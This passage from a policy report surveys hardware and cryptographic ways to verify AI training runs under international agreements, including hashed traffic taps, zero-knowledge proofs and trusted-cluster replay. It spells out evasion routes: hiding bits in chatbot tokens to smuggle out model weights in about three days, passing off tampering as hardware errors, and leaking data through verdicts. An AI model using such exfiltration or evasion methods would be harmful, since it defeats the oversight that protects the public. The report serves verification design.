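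Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The device also uses random numbers from a joint coin toss to overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages.

This is meant to stop the trainer from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. The analysis concentrates on data centres that serve chatbots, where the answers can carry hidden messages. Replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A data centre that only trains models sends out much less, so it would probably be easier to guard.

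*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes tapping the cables between servers inside the data centre. During training, the servers constantly exchange weights and gradients. If the software is fully deterministic, the declared run determines exactly what they send. The inspector's taps hash this traffic, and the trainer deposits Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step. If the chips perform a different run, the traffic won't match the log, and if they perform extra steps, the taps will record too many exchanges.

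The inspector commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after the trainer's deposits are final. The seed determines which steps to check and which numbers within them. The trainer reruns those steps on its own chips and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the selected numbers follow from the committed data and weights. The inspector doesn't see the data or weights, so this design needs no trusted cluster.

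Sampling happens at two levels. Within a matrix multiplication, the proof checks 4,605 entries of the result. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is about 10^-20. The inspector might also check 1,000 steps of the run. If 1% of all steps are false, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^1000, or 0.004%. In a run as long as OPEN-1B, the sample would still miss a single false step about 98.8% of the time.

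Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the software deterministic. An earlier estimate of the overhead for zero-knowledge proofs of training was about 500,000 times. The new figure is plausible for the trainer's routine work, but nobody has yet done the most difficult part, which is to produce a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. The team calls this proof its riskiest milestone and says failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

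The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models involve at least one of these. The taps can't capture traffic between chips in the same server, so they would miss a run small enough to fit on one server.

| Proposal | Evidence from the hardware | What it assumes | What exists |
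|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes of the weights in chip memory at random moments | Tampering leaves marks, and governments know where the chips are | A design |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all traffic in and out of the data centre | Data can't leave any other way, such as by radio or through the power lines | A design and a software simulation, but no device |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Hashes of the traffic between servers | The taps are honest, training is deterministic, and the proofs are feasible | A design, with cost measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model |

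Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need about three years for a proof of concept that others could deploy, and they list 13 open problems.

Outsiders can also check finished models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. A model without a match must have come from an undeclared run. This method doesn't cover models that their makers keep secret.

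### One inspection from start to finish

No one has yet carried out a complete inspection of this kind on a very large run. The sequence below combines Shavit's snapshots and trusted cluster with the deposits and draws from earlier sections.

Suppose the run uses 16,384 chips, as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did, and lasts 60 days. With 1,000 segments, each takes 86 minutes. A full checkpoint, counted as before, takes up about 4.9 terabytes.

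1. **Declaration.** The trainer registers the run, the serial numbers of its chips, the number of segments and the rule for the draw. The inspector keeps the declaration and issues a run identifier.
2. **Data commitment.** Before the first step, the trainer deposits hashes of its code, settings, starting weights and data. The inspector holds the hashes, and only the trainer holds the files.
3. **Rolling deposits.** Each day, the trainer deposits a Merkle root covering about 17 new segments, and the chips take their random snapshots. By the end, the trainer is storing 4.9 petabytes of checkpoints. The inspector has 60 roots, which take up less than two kilobytes.
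4. **Draw.** After the last deposit, a beacon value selects 29 segments, and both sides learn the list at the same time. The inspector also picks chips at random from everything the trainer owns, examines them, and reads their snapshot hashes.
5. **Opening.** The trainer loads the selected checkpoints, batches and code into the trusted cluster, along with the weights behind the snapshots. The 58 checkpoints alone come to about 280 terabytes. The inspector supplies the deposited hashes, and the cluster checks that the files match them. The inspector never sees the files.
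6. **Replay.** The cluster replays the 29 segments. For each snapshot, it also trains from the previous checkpoint to the moment of the snapshot and compares the result with the weights the chip recorded.
7. **Verdict.** The cluster outputs "passed" or "failed" and erases the files. The trainer keeps its originals, and the inspector keeps the hashes and the verdict. A failure starts an investigation.

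If the trusted cluster has 1,024 chips of the same speed, the 29 segments take about four weeks. Each snapshot takes half as long as a segment on average, so 29 snapshots would add two weeks. Snapshots from other jobs, even small ones, need logs too, because without a log the inspector can't tell a small run from a piece of a large one.

The cluster can also check whether the run complied with the law, for instance by counting its arithmetic operations or testing the final model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it can report short answers without revealing the data behind them. Replay can't expose a rigged program, such as the one in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that merely copies finished weights out of the data, so the cluster also has to check the code.

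It is hard to give the run a simple pass or fail, because even an honest trainer's chips sometimes make errors that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Even at the lower rate, the 23.6 million GPU-hour run in this example would contain about 236 errors, about seven of them in the 29 segments. If each error changed the weights, an honest trainer would almost never pass 29 exact comparisons.

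The two sides could trace each mismatch to a single operation, as the referee does in Verde, and excuse isolated errors up to an agreed limit. A dishonest trainer might then disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors, and telling them apart is one of the 13 open problems.

### What the inspector could still learn

The trusted cluster protects the trainer's secrets only if the verdict is the only information that leaves it. Shavit's cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, and a neutral third party or both sides together would run it. Each type of chip might need a separate cluster. Both sides would also have to trust the cluster's own chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single way of checking how a chip was made gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

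A one-word verdict can leak information if the inspector writes the program that produces it. For example, the program could output "failed" whenever a particular digit of a particular weight is odd. The trainer will want to read the program before it runs, but Shavit wants inspectors to keep some tests secret so that a forger can't prepare for them. A second commitment, made by the inspector, could meet both needs. The inspector would deposit a hash of its test program before training and reveal the program after the trainer's last deposit. The trainer could then check the program for hidden leaks but could no longer change its log to suit the tests.

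Hashes hide the weights, but the inspector still learns something about the run. The number and timing of the deposits show how long training took and how fast it went. In the zero-knowledge design, the inspector can infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. In Shavit's design, the trainer may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the inspector can choose which parts to examine.

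Salts stop the inspector from testing guesses against the training log. Network traffic is partly predictable too, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the taps mix a secret key, hidden from the inspector, into each hash. The inspector then has to trust that nobody has tampered with the taps or set them up to help the trainer, and the design leaves open how to rule out either.

In the gateway design, the trainer gets its own copy of every hash that goes to the inspector, so it can confirm that nothing else is sent over the cable. The trainer also controls when the hashes leave, because the hashing device could otherwise send messages through small variations in timing.

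### How far adoption has got

By early December 2026, no government or leading AI company appeared to have tried or adopted this kind of inspection for a large model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on those developers to report the figure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such reports.

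Ansari classifies cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. That seems too harsh for small models, since systems built by Xia and colleagues and by Liu and Sharma work on models with billions of parameters. The classification is fair for a treaty, where the trainer may be a government with the means to attack the system.

Treaty proposals often include this idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four include cryptographic proof of training, three include rerunning declared workloads, and five include at least one of the two. Seven include on-site inspectors.

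Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutting down a data centre as the reliable last resort. Replay and similar checks would allow permitted work to continue. David (in Somerville) (2026) similarly argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off because verification tools aren't ready, and that better tools would let them switch back on.

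Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and replaying declared runs doesn't find them. But Scher gives a reason to inspect declared runs anyway. A group that develops forbidden methods in a small secret data centre would want to use them on a large cluster, and inspectors are most likely to know about the large clusters. If inspectors review the code of every run there, they could spot the new methods.

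Recent plans involve simpler audits. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In November, Lifland proposed that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026).

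*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database of workloads for such reports. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Governments would also have to agree on what inspectors may see. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

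Gensyn's OPEN-1B is the closest thing to a working example, but Gensyn had no secrets to protect. Shavit suggested that companies with secrets could start now by publishing hashed logs of their large runs and helping one another check them. This wouldn't rule out undeclared runs, but it would show whether the method is practical at that scale.
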